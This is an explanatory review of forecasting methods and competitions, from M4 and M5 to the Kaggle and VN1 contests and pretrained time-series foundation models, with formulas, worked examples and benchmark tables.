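For a yearly series with 14 observations and noise variance σ², a model with two parameters has an expected squared error of 1.14σ² on new data, and one with seven has 1.5σ². The larger model is the better choice only if the smaller one misses a real pattern that adds more than 0.36σ² to its squared error. With 700 observations, that threshold falls to 0.007σ². Because the threshold is proportional to σ², the missed pattern must also be stronger in a noisier series to justify the larger model.

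The perceptron in the 2018 study had up to five inputs and eleven hidden units, or up to 78 weights, and it learned them from between 63 and 108 months of data. The formula does not apply exactly to neural networks, because training usually stops before the weights fit the data as closely as they could, but the effect is in the same direction. Automatic ARIMA has a safeguard that the perceptron lacked, because it chooses among models with a criterion that penalizes every parameter.

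Cross-learning fits one model to many series, which can reduce the error added by estimating parameters. If a thousand yearly series share a pattern, a model fitted to all of them has 14,000 observations, and even a hundred parameters add less than 1% to the expected error. Both of the leading M4 entries used cross-learning.

### M4: the data, the score and the pure learned models

M4 had 100,000 series, of which 23,000 were yearly, 24,000 quarterly and 48,000 monthly. The other 5,000 were weekly, daily or hourly. Some histories were very short. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (Cawood and van Zyl, 2022) gives minimum lengths of 13 observations for the yearly series and 16 for the quarterly ones. Entrants forecast the yearly series six years ahead, the quarterly series eight quarters ahead, the monthly series 18 months ahead and the hourly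 series 48 hours ahead.

The organisers ranked entries by the overall weighted average (OWA), which combines two of the measures described earlier and divides each by the score of Naïve2:

OWA = ½ · (sMAPE ÷ sMAPE of Naïve2 + MASE ÷ MASE of Naïve2)

Naïve2 scores 1, and lower is better. The organisers average each measure over all the series before dividing, so a single series that Naïve2 forecast almost perfectly cannot distort the score.

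The M4 competition's main benchmark, Comb, was the plain average of simple, trended and damped-trend exponential smoothing. Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, recomputed the benchmarks with a new software toolkit and obtained an sMAPE of 12.67% and a MASE of 1.69 for Comb, against 13.56% and 1.91 for Naïve2. The ratios, 0.93 and 0.88, average to an OWA of about 0.91.

*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat Naïve2. Oreshkin and colleagues give the six entries' ranks as 23, 37, 38, 48, 54 and 57 out of 60. The best of them, a neural network, had an OWA of 0.915, against 0.861 for the best purely statistical entry.

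The organisers also ran two simple neural networks as benchmarks, but their results understated how accurate the networks could be. When Löning and Király reran them with newer software, the perceptron's sMAPE fell by 5% to 62%, depending on the frequency of the data, and the recurrent network's by 9% to 33%. The rerun networks still had OWA scores of 1.156 and 1.067, worse than the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. The recurrent network had taken the organisers about 45 days of computing, while Theta took 13 minutes.

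### The winner: exponential smoothing with a neural network

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won M4 with a hybrid method. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) explains that exponential smoothing estimates the level and seasonality of each series, while a neural network trained on many series predicts the trend.

1. Each series has its own level l and seasonal factors s, which follow the smoothing formulas

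   l(t) = α·y(t)/s(t) + (1−α)·l(t−1)

   s(t+12) = β·y(t)/l(t) + (1−β)·s(t)

The program keeps 14 smoothing numbers for each series: α, β and twelve starting seasonal factors. It takes a window of recent values, divides each by the latest level and by its seasonal factor, and takes logarithms. This puts large and small series on the same scale but preserves the strength of the trend. A recurrent neural network, shared by thousands of series, reads the window along with a label for the type of data, such as finance or industry. It outputs a path for the next 18 months relative to the current level. The program then reverses the scaling with F(T+h) = exp(network output) · l(T) · s(T+h), where l(T) is the latest level and s(T+h) is the seasonal factor for the month being forecast. If the level is 200, the December factor is 1.3 and the network's output for December is 0.05, the forecast is 200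 × 1.3 × 1.051 = 273. Training adjusts the network's weights and every series' smoothing numbers at the same time to reduce the forecast error. The final forecast averages several training runs and several late stages of each run.

Analysts usually remove the season before training the network. Smyl's M4 entry instead uses the forecast error to correct the seasonal factors. He had earlier built neural networks for the M3 data, but they lost to his own statistical models in every category, partly because the separate seasonal adjustment worked badly. The M4 entry also needed a lot of careful design. Smyl thinks it might not have won without a penalty for a level that fluctuates too much. The network's design differed from one frequency to the next, and he thinks some of these designs were probably tuned too closely to his practice tests.

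### The runner-up: learned weights for simple forecasts

*FFORMA* (feature-based forecast model averaging), by Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2018), took second place in M4. It learns how to weight the forecasts of simple methods based on the features of each series, and does not forecast the series directly.

In the training phase, the program cuts the end off each series and fits every method in a pool to what is left. The pool had nine members, nearly all statistical, according to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022). The program forecasts the missing end with each method and records the errors. It also describes each shortened series by a list of features, such as the strength of its trend and season. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) puts the number of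 features at 42. Gradient boosting then learns a rule that turns features into weights. As set out in *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022), it minimises

Σₙ Σₘ wₘ(fₙ) · Lₘ(fₙ)

where fₙ holds the features of series n, wₘ is the weight on method m and Lₘ is that method's error on the series. To forecast, the program computes the features of the full series, looks up the weights and averages the methods' forecasts accordingly.

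If Theta had an error of 0.8 on one series and ARIMA 1.2, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give a loss of 0.92, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.84. Putting all the weight on Theta would give the lowest loss on this series, but the rule has to assign the same weights to all series with the same features, and ARIMA will have done better on some of them.

FFORMA's OWA was 14% lower than that of an equal-weighted average of the same nine methods. This is an exception to the forecast combination puzzle, probably because FFORMA estimated its weights from a very large collection of series.

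### Margins over the averaging benchmark

Smyl's hybrid had an sMAPE nearly 10% lower than Comb's. Oreshkin and colleagues list the official OWA scores as 0.821 for Smyl and 0.838 for Montero-Manso and colleagues. Löning and Király's scores allow a direct comparison with Comb by frequency. Their totals differ slightly from the official ones because they weight each frequency's OWA by its number of series.

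| Data | Series | Smyl's hybrid | FFORMA | Best statistical entry | Comb | Best pure learned entry | Random forest, one series at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.776 | 0.886 | 0.859 | 0.967 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.939 | 1.014 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 0.836 | 0.858 | 0.904 | 0.930 | 0.941 | 0.994 |
| Weekly | 359 | 0.851 | 0.796 | 0.964 | 0.911 | 0.996 | 1.015 |
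| Daily | 4,227 | 1.046 | 1.019 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 1.071 | 1.078 |
| Hourly | 414 | 0.440 | 0.484 | 1.009 | 1.506 | 0.634 | 0.493 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.876 | 0.914 | 0.926 | 0.994 |

By this measure, the hybrid's error was 9% below Comb's and FFORMA's was 7% below. The best statistical entry, a refined version of Theta, had an error about 4% below Comb's and narrowly beat the hybrid on yearly series, where histories are often shortest. On daily data, both leading entries did worse than Naïve2, and no entry in the table beat it by more than 2%. After the competition closed, Smyl improved the hybrid's daily and weekly forecasts by letting the smoothing parameters adjust faster in training.

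M4 also asked for 95% prediction intervals, which forecasters usually make too narrow. The University of Nicosia says the two leading methods were the first the organisers knew of to get the coverage right.

Löning and Király object that M4 put methods that learn from many series in the same ranking as methods that use only one. Smyl's hybrid and FFORMA learn from many series, so their margins over Comb and Theta, which use only one, reflect the value of cross-learning as well as machine learning. Cross-learning was not enough by itself, since many of the unsuccessful learned entries also trained on many series.

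### N-BEATS, a pure neural network

Makridakis and the other organisers concluded from M4 that forecasting should move toward hybrids and combinations. Oreshkin and colleagues, most of them at Element AI, set out to show that a neural network could forecast well without a statistical component. Their network, N-BEATS, is a stack of identical blocks, each made of a few layers of simple units. The first block receives a window of recent values, two to seven times as long as the forecast horizon, and produces a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the window it can account for. The network subtracts the reconstruction from the window and passes the remainder to the next block, which does the same. The final forecast is the sum of the partial ones.

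The generic version has no components designed for trends or seasons. A second version forces some blocks to output smooth curves and others repeating waves, so a user can see the trend and the season separately. Each network is trained on all the series of one frequency, and the published forecast is the median over 180 networks that differ in window length, training target and random starting weights.

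The generic version of N-BEATS had an OWA of 0.797 on M4, and combining its two versions lowered this to 0.795. The combined score was 3% lower than that of Smyl's hybrid, 8% lower than that of the best statistical entry and 13% lower than that of the best pure learned entry of 2018. On M3, the combined version had an sMAPE of 12.37%, against Theta's 13.01%. N-BEATS beat the best statistical methods on both data sets without using any of them, so the poor results of the six pure learned entries in 2018 did not show that neural networks in general were worse.

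This result deserves a little less weight than a win in the competition itself, partly because the M4 test data were already public. Oreshkin and colleagues tuned their design on a separate validation period, but they knew which ideas had worked in M4, and readers can't tell how many versions they tried. They also trained the networks directly on sMAPE and MASE, the two components of the OWA score, whereas most classical software does not optimize these measures. Some of the accuracy comes from averaging 180 networks, each of which took between half an hour and two hours to train on a graphics processor. These points don't make it likely that the gap to the statistical methods is spurious. Cawood and van Zyl reached similar accuracy another way, by adding Smyl's hybrid to the pool of methods that FFORMA weights. M4 has since become a common test for models trained in advance on other series.

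### Hourly series and missing information

Simple learned models did poorly in M4, except on the hourly series. Löning and Király trained a random forest separately on each series, using ordinary software. Over all the data it had an OWA of 0.994, hardly better than Naïve2. On the hourly series it had an OWA of 0.493, compared with 0.440 for Smyl's hybrid and 1.009 for the best statistical entry. The random forest's lead over the statistical methods was statistically significant, but its gap to the hybrid was not.

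Gradient boosting scored 0.496 on the same series, and a linear regression on recent values scored 0.501. A linear regression lacks the flexibility that people usually credit for the success of machine learning, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere. The hourly histories have at least 700 observations, enough to estimate a separate weight for each of the last 24 hours, while a yearly series of 13 observations is too short for that. But the sample is only 414 hourly series, all in the category "other". They make up 0.4% of M4, so success on them barely changes an entrant's total.

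M4's emphasis on yearly, quarterly and monthly data and the lack of other information about the series therefore affected its results. Without the starting dates, a model could not know which observations fell on a weekend or in December, and Smyl had only the category label to add. Machine learning had already done well in fields such as energy forecasting, where, as Smyl notes, the series are often numerous and long and come with explanatory variables. *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (2019), by practitioners at Google, praises the competition but notes differences between it and forecasting in practice. The organisers announced that M5 would include explanatory variables, and its retail data also provided much more closely related series for cross-learning.

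## Many related series: the Kaggle and M5 competitions

A retail chain can give forecasters far more to work with than M4 did, including daily sales of thousands of products in many stores, prices, promotions and holidays. Learned models have beaten simple baselines by wider margins in competitions with this kind of data than in M4. In M5, the best documented of these competitions, the gain was large for sales totals but small for a single product in a single store.

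### Six Kaggle contests

Six such contests ran on Kaggle between 2014 and 2018. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed them and compared their data with M3 and M4. The Kaggle series were daily or weekly. In four of the contests, more than 98% of the series included periods with no sales or visits, whereas the M4 organisers excluded such series. Most entrants knew which store or department a series came from, and many had data on promotions, holidays or weather.

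| Contest | Series | Target | Winning method | Relative error, 1st place | Relative error, 50th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales (2014) | 3,331 | Weekly sales by department | Exponential smoothing and ARIMA, after removing noise across series | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Walmart Stormy Weather (2015) | 255 | Daily unit sales around storms | Regression | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rossmann (2015) | 1,115 | Daily sales by store | Gradient boosting | 0.26 | 0.29 |
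| Wikipedia (2017) | about 145,000 | Daily page views | Recurrent neural networks | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | about 210,000 | Daily unit sales by product and store | Gradient boosting and neural networks | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Recruit Restaurant (2018) | 821 | Daily restaurant visits | Gradient boosting and neural networks | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The relative errors use the better of the no-change and seasonal no-change forecasts as the baseline, which was the seasonal one in every contest except Wikipedia. Each contest had its own error measure, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

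Every winner's error was more than a quarter below that of a seasonal no-change forecast, but that baseline is weak when promotions drive sales. In the contest run by the drugstore chain Rossmann, the winner's error was 74% below the baseline's but only 31% below that of a table of median sales for each store, weekday, year and promotion status. In Walmart Store Sales, the third-place entrant finished 4% behind the winner with a forecast that lined up the holidays, averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year and adjusted for growth. In the Wikipedia contest, an entry that relied on moving medians and Kalman filters, which revise an estimate with each new observation, came eighth, about 6% behind the winner.

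Statistical methods won the first two contests and learned models won the other four. Bojer and Meldgaard attribute the change mainly to the data, since the later contests had many zeros and most had useful outside information. But XGBoost, the gradient-boosting software that the Rossmann winner used, came out only after the first contest, so these results don't show whether learned models would win the first two today. Promotions, holidays and restaurant reservations improved forecasts in most contests that supplied them. Weather and economic data hardly helped, even though contestants received the actual values for the forecast period, which a real forecaster would not have had.

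All six winners averaged several models and used some cross-learning. Before M5 began, Bojer and Meldgaard predicted that cross-learning would win it, and that boosted trees and neural networks would both beat the statistical benchmarks.

### The M5 data and score

Walmart supplied daily unit sales of 3,049 food, household and hobby products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, from January 2011 to June 2016. Entrants also received weekly prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which stores in each state accepted federal food benefits. They forecast the 30,490 product-store series for 23 May to 19 June 2016. The organisers then summed these forecasts at eleven higher levels, from one product across a state to total sales in the ten stores.

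The score was the weighted root mean squared scaled error (WRMSSE). It adds up RMSSE(i), the scaled error described earlier, over every series i, with a weight w(i) for each:

WRMSSE = Σ w(i) · RMSSE(i), with w(i) = (1/12) · (dollar sales of series i ÷ total dollar sales)

where dollar sales cover the last 28 days of training data. A store with 10% of sales has a weight of 0.0083. The weights at each of the twelve levels add up to 1/12, so the single series for total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. An entrant could therefore gain more by getting the total right than by improving thousands of individual forecasts.

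### How the winning trees worked

The winner was YeonJun Im, a South Korean university undergraduate with little forecasting experience. Im used LightGBM, a free library for gradient boosting. According to Makridakis and colleagues, the inputs were past sales, prices, promotions, special events, the calendar and labels for the product and store.

Most product-store series contain many zeros and a few large values. Im therefore trained the trees with a loss function derived from the Tweedie distribution, which allows a positive probability of exactly zero and a long tail of larger values. If y is actual sales, μ is the forecast and p is a number between 1 and 2, the loss for one case is

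y·μ^(1−p)/(p−1) + μ^(2−p)/(2−p)

In the earlier example, a product sells nothing on three days out of five and five units on each of the other two. With p = 1.5, the average loss is 6 for a forecast of one unit, 5.66 for two units and 6 for four units. The loss is lowest at the product's average sales of two units, which is also the forecast that a squared-error score such as WRMSSE rewards.

Im made two kinds of model. A recursive model forecasts one day ahead, then treats that forecast as actual sales when forecasting the next day, and continues this way through day 28. It can use recent sales, but an early error affects later forecasts. A direct model forecasts each day using only information available at the start, so errors don't carry forward, but it must ignore some recent sales. In Im's practice tests, the recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable.

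Im trained a recursive and a direct model for each store (10), each store-category pair (30) and each store-department pair (70), for a total of 220 models. The final forecast for each product-store series was the simple average of the forecasts from the six models that covered it. Im chose this combination by testing on four successive 28-day windows and comparing the average error and how much it varied.

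The runner-up also averaged LightGBM models, then scaled their forecasts to match N-BEATS forecasts of the upper levels. N-BEATS is a neural network that had beaten the M4 winner after that contest closed. The third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks. Makridakis and colleagues write that all the top 50 teams used machine learning, but they obtained descriptions from only 17, nearly all of which had used LightGBM.

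### Who beat the baselines

Of the 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat the no-change forecast and 35.8% beat the seasonal no-change forecast. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks. That benchmark automatically picks an exponential smoothing model for each product-store series and adds up the forecasts. Five teams beat it by more than 20%, and 106 by more than 10%. If every team had picked its best submission, 12.2% would have beaten the exponential smoothing benchmark.

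Im's WRMSSE was 0.520, which was 70% below that of the no-change forecast, 39% below that of the seasonal no-change forecast and 22.4% below that of exponential smoothing. Only the comparison with exponential smoothing is a fair measure of what the trees added.

The organisers' benchmarks included a small neural network and a random forest, each in a local and a cross-learning version. These four learned models scored between 0.961 and 1.065, all worse than the seasonal no-change forecast, which scored 0.847. They received only the last 14 days of sales and, in the cross-learning versions, two statistics about zeros and variability. They had no calendar or price data. Neither using a learned model nor cross-learning was enough to beat the simple baseline.

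### Where the margin shrank

| Level | Series | Seasonal no-change | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Winner's gain over exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.560 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| State | 3 | 0.673 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| Store | 10 | 0.718 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.888 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.223 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
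| Product and state | 9,147 | 1.205 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4% |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 1.176 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
| All twelve levels | 42,840 | 0.847 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

The top nine levels contain only 154 series but account for more than nine-tenths of the winner's gain. At the product-store level, whose forecasts guide what a store stocks, the best team beat exponential smoothing by only 4.4%. The runner-up ranked 48th among the top 50 at that level.

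Adding series together makes their common patterns easier to forecast. Suppose each of 100 products sells one extra unit at weekends and also varies at random with a standard deviation of 3 units. For one product, the weekend effect is a third as large as the noise. For the total, the weekend effect is 100 units, but the noise is only 3 × √100 = 30 units if the products vary independently. A model that estimates the weekend effect well has a big advantage on the total but almost none on a single product, where most of the error is unpredictable noise.

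### Simple methods and the cost of complexity

In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) argues that the success of simple methods in M5 received too little attention. Kolassa, who works at the software company SAP, proposes 7.5% as a rough prior probability that a new method will beat exponential smoothing. Im's forecasts had a lower squared error than exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series, and exponential smoothing beat all five prize-winners on 19.3% of them.

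The 7.5% figure understates what a serious team can expect, because many entrants made one attempt and left. 2,939 teams submitted nothing after the practice phase. If none of them was among the 415 successful teams, the success rate for the rest was 16%. That is still low, and Kolassa answers the point about casual entrants by arguing that a learned model evidently takes more work than plugging together standard software.

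The choice of retailer may also have helped exponential smoothing. Walmart keeps prices steady and runs few promotions, so past sales predict future sales better there than at chains that rely on special offers. Kolassa expects methods that use promotion data to have a clearer advantage at such chains. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) compares Walmart's sales patterns with those of other retailers but leaves out prices and promotions, so it cannot settle this question.

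Kolassa also doubts that small gains in accuracy save much money. Suppose a shop will sell three units in a week, has none in stock and can order only in packs of eight. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but both lead the shop to order one pack. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 came in single units, and the most common pack size was 12. Makridakis and colleagues had cited studies in which better forecasts reduced stocks, but Kolassa points out that those studies dealt with cases such as monthly drug sales and aircraft spare parts. The M5 organisers accept that they had no data on Walmart's costs and could not put a monetary value on accuracy.

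Computing time is a weaker objection to learned models when there are many series. In *The Nixtlaverse*, Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026) timed forecasting software from their company, Nixtla, on sets of 100 to 30,490 M5 series. The time to fit statistical models grew roughly in proportion to the number of series, while the time to train a neural network hardly changed, because the researchers had fixed the amount of training in advance. The staff time needed to prepare inputs and check results is harder to reduce.

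### How much of the ranking was luck

M5 had one test period of 28 days. In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) ran Im's code on that period and the four 28-day periods before it, and compared it with two models of their own. One was a separate linear regression for each product-store series, with prices, weekdays, months and events as inputs. The other was a LightGBM model that forecast the 70 store-department totals and divided each among its products according to their recent shares of sales. Lower scores are better.

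| 28 days from | Winner's method, total sales | Winner's method, product-store level | Winner's method, all levels | Separate regressions, all levels | Store-department model, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2016 | 0.455 | 0.823 | 0.617 | 0.852 | 0.534 |
| 29 February | 0.470 | 0.835 | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.631 |
| 28 March | 0.232 | 0.856 | 0.518 | 0.592 | 0.509 |
| 25 April | 0.540 | 0.825 | 0.634 | 0.661 | 0.576 |
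| 23 May (official test) | 0.201 | 0.866 | 0.518 | 0.669 | 0.567 |

The winner's method was steady for individual products but erratic for total sales. It did worse in three of the four earlier test periods than in the official one, even though Im had tuned the models on most or all of those dates, which should have improved its scores there. The store-department model beat the winner's method in every period except the official one. Ma and Fildes conclude that the final M5 ranking was "somewhat of a lottery". The fourth-placed team had seen poor scores in its own practice tests and was surprised to win a prize.

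The instability comes from adding up errors that move together. If N series have forecast errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their total is

N·σ²·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ]

With 30,490 series and a correlation of only 0.001, the term in brackets is about 31. Bad weather that keeps shoppers at home for a day can produce a correlation that large, and the correlation changes from month to month. Im's training procedure minimised the error of each product-store forecast separately and ignored these correlations.

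Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, found a similar problem without changing the dates. They split the product-store series at random into two halves, ranked the teams on each half and repeated this 76 times. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.29 for the top five teams and 0.56 for the top 50. For the top 50, it rose to 0.93 when they scored only the product-store level. The low correlations came mostly from the upper levels, where the score depends on a few series, and from weighting by dollar sales.

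These findings cast much more doubt on the order of the prize-winners than on the case for learned models. All of the top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by at least 14%, and those that described their methods had mostly used similar ones. Ma and Fildes did not rerun exponential smoothing on the earlier dates, but their separate regressions are a reasonable substitute, since they scored 0.669 in the official period against 0.671 for exponential smoothing. The regressions also used prices and events, which exponential smoothing did not. Im's method beat the regressions in all five periods, by between 4% and 28%. The average gain was 16%, compared with 22% in the official result. Ma and Fildes asked future organisers to use several test periods, and M6 used twelve.

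### Why cross-learning helps

The M5 benchmarks are a fairly clean test of cross-learning because the organisers ran the same two algorithms with and without it. At the product-store level, a small neural network trained on all the series had 2.4% lower error than separate networks trained on each series, and cross-learning cut the random forest's error by 0.9%. For total sales, though, the cross-learning forest was 11% worse than the separate forests, again because its errors added up across series instead of cancelling.

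Ma and Fildes varied how many series they pooled while keeping the algorithm the same. For recursive LightGBM models, the average product-store score over the five periods was 0.844 with one model for each store and department, 0.841 for each store and category, 0.837 for each store and 0.833 with a single model for everything. More pooling helped every time, but the total improvement was only about 1%. The separate regressions scored 0.928, but they differ from the LightGBM models in algorithm as well as pooling, so much of that larger gap may come from the trees' ability to represent non-linear effects.

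Cross-learning lets developers estimate one set of parameters from many series, and it also helps them choose a model design. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* explains that they can safely compare many designs on held-out data when thousands of series contribute, whereas on one short series the design that scores best often does so by luck. The paper also cautions that published comparisons may overstate the advantage of shared models, because people rarely turn to automatic forecasting for problems that a simple, specialised model already solves.

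Forecasters have since looked for compromises between one model for all series and a separate model for each. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) trains shared models on groups of series, much as Im did with stores and departments. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that most forecasting studies by then included at least one shared model for comparison.

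It is unclear how much of the M5 result came from cross-learning. *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* (Bojer, 2022) points out that the same algorithm beat the statistical benchmarks by a wide margin in some entries and lost to them in others. A typical entry combined choices about inputs, training data, loss function, pooling and averaging, and entrants rarely reported how much each contributed. Bojer recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure the change in error. Without these tests, a company that copies a winning entry can't tell which parts it needs.

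### VN1: a no-change forecast in twelfth place

VN1, a 2024 contest, had more than 250 entrants, who forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location at online sellers. Its organiser, the consultant Nicolas Vandeput, described the results in the forecasting journal Foresight (2025). The score added two kinds of error:

Score = Σ|F − y| ÷ Σy + |Σ(F − y)| ÷ Σy

The first term measures the errors on individual series, and the second measures how much the forecasts were too high or too low overall. The winners, Philip Stubbs and Jakub Figura, scored 46.4% with a combination of LightGBM, seasonal ARIMA and a simple seasonal index. The no-change forecast scored 50.7%, so the winners improved on it by 8%. One entrant tested several models, then submitted the no-change forecast and came twelfth.

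Timing explains much of this result. The last training week ended just after New Year, when sales had fallen from their December peak, and the forecast ran from January to the start of April. A 12-week moving average included the holiday sales, so its forecasts were far too high and it scored 80.5%. Vandeput thinks the no-change forecast would probably have lost its advantage over the moving average if the contest had started a few weeks later. He normally advises against using the no-change forecast as a benchmark because it is too easy to beat, but more than 200 VN1 entrants failed to beat it. An entrant who compared a model only with the moving average could have reported a 35% improvement even if the model was worse than the no-change forecast.

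Most of the top 20 used LightGBM, and most of them averaged several models. Nearly all produced their forecasts in ten minutes or less, while the winners needed more than four hours because they used ARIMA. The fifth-placed entry combined LightGBM with TimesFM, a large model that Google had trained on other series.

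## Models trained in advance on other series

TimesFM, which the fifth-placed VN1 entry used, is a pretrained time-series model, also called a time-series foundation model. Such models extend cross-learning to series outside their training data. The shared models in M5 were trained on thousands of series, including the ones they had to forecast. The developers of a pretrained model fix its weights once, and a user then supplies only the history of a new series. By late 2026 the best of these models had errors about a third lower than the seasonal no-change forecast on public benchmarks. Their lead over good statistical methods is smaller, and on some data it disappears.

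### The linear model that beat transformers

Most pretrained models are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A transformer's attention layers update each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the others, using weights computed from the elements themselves. A forecast for December can therefore draw mainly on earlier Decembers.

Around 2021, researchers designed several elaborate transformers for long-range forecasting and trained each on a single data set, such as electricity use or road traffic. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), Zeng, Chen and colleagues compared them with a one-layer linear model, which forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of the last L values:

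F(T+h) = Σ w(h,i)·y(T−i), with i running from 0 to L−1

With a window of 336 values and a horizon of 96, this model has 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights, while the transformers had millions. The linear model and two close variants beat the transformers on nine public data sets, often with a squared error 20% to 50% lower. On exchange rates, even the no-change forecast beat the transformers. When the researchers shuffled the past exchange rates, the transformers' errors hardly changed, so they made little use of the order of events.

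A change to their inputs made transformers competitive again. PatchTST, which appeared a few months later, groups consecutive values into patches, so its attention layers compare stretches of a series instead of single points. It was more accurate than the linear model on most of the same data. Most pretrained models now use patches, according to *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on two models from The Forecasting Company.

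### How a pretrained model works

The smaller of the two, t0-alpha, has 102 million parameters. It turns a history into a forecast in four steps:

1. The program rescales the series. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that is almost linear near zero and compresses extreme values. If the mean is 200 and the standard deviation 40, a value of 260 becomes 1.5 and then 1.19. A freak value of 1,000 becomes 20 and then 3.7.
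2. It cuts the series into patches of 32 consecutive values. A small network converts each patch, along with markers for missing values, into a list of 512 numbers.
3. The patches pass through 24 attention layers. Sixteen of them combine each patch with earlier patches of the same series. The other eight combine patches from related series, such as a product's sales and its price.
4. From the last patch, the network outputs five quantiles for each future step, at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The actual value should fall below the 90% quantile nine times in ten. The program reverses the scaling, and the 50% quantile, the median, serves as the point forecast.

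In training, the network forecasts the next 32 values at every patch boundary of every series. The developers score each quantile q with the pinball loss:

loss = q·(y − F) if y is at least F, and (1 − q)·(F − y) otherwise

For a 90% quantile forecast of 150, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the actual value is 160, but only 0.1 × 10 = 1 if it is 140. The average loss is lowest when the actual value exceeds the forecast one time in ten, which is the correct rate for a 90% quantile. The scaling uses only values up to the forecast date, which avoids a common source of leakage.

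The developers also blank out random stretches of the input during training, and the network has to forecast across the gaps. It uses the same ability to forecast a new series. Suppose a shop has 300 days of sales and wants a forecast for the next four weeks. The program pads the history to ten patches and adds an empty eleventh, which the network fills in. The weights don't change, and the input doesn't include the fact that the data are daily or that weeks have seven days, so the network has to infer the weekly pattern from the history.

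### Why this could solve the shortage of data

The small networks that lost on the M3 data had too few observations to estimate their weights well. The training collections for t0-alpha contain about 150 billion values to predict, or roughly 1,500 per parameter. The model doesn't need to fit any weights to a new series, and uses the series' history only to identify which patterns from the training data it resembles.

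Only about a sixth of those 150 billion values are real records. The rest are blends of real series, random curves with trends and cycles, and simulated systems in which some series drive others. Simulated data are unlimited, but they help only if real series behave in similar ways.

A pretrained model still needs enough of a series' history to show its pattern. Meyer, Sole and colleagues tested t0-alpha on twelve tasks with only the last 64 values of each series. Its error was 3.7% higher than with the full history on daily or less frequent data, but 42% higher on hourly data, where 64 values cover less than three days.

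### Standing on public benchmarks in late 2026

Most comparisons use three benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks, each a data set at one frequency and horizon. fev-bench has 100 tasks, 42 of which include extra information such as weather or promotions. TIME has 98 tasks from 50 newer data sets. All three divide a model's error on each task by the error of the seasonal no-change forecast, then take the geometric mean of the ratios. The table gives relative errors from Meyer, Sole and colleagues, with fev-bench's skill scores converted to the same form. The probability columns average the pinball loss over nine quantiles.

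| Model | Parameters (millions) | GIFT-Eval, point | GIFT-Eval, probability | fev-bench, probability | TIME, point | TIME, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (Google) | 331 | 0.667 | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.640 | 0.536 |
| t0-beta | 256 | 0.687 | 0.474 | 0.533 | 0.665 | 0.555 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version (Datadog) | 2,450 | 0.696 | 0.476 | 0.556 | 0.642 | 0.539 |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 119 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.527 | 0.662 | 0.556 |
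| t0-alpha | 102 | 0.724 | 0.494 | 0.578 | 0.685 | 0.572 |
| Moirai 2.0 (Salesforce) | 11 | 0.728 | 0.516 | 0.607 | 0.703 | 0.589 |

The gains are larger for probability forecasts, probably because the seasonal no-change rule gives only crude ones. TimesFM-3 leads every column. Its developers, Jain and Sen (2026), announced it in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August as significantly better than other models. But size adds little accuracy here, since Moirai 2.0 has a thirtieth of its parameters and a point error only 9% higher on GIFT-Eval.

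The seasonal no-change forecast is a weak baseline for some of these series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts the short-horizon GIFT-Eval data into eight groups by structure. Across the groups, TimesFM-3's error relative to that baseline ranges from 0.51 to 0.70. In one group, TimesFM-3 scores 0.60 and the drift method, the best simple rule, scores 0.81. The model's error there is 40% lower than the seasonal no-change forecast's but 26% lower than drift's.

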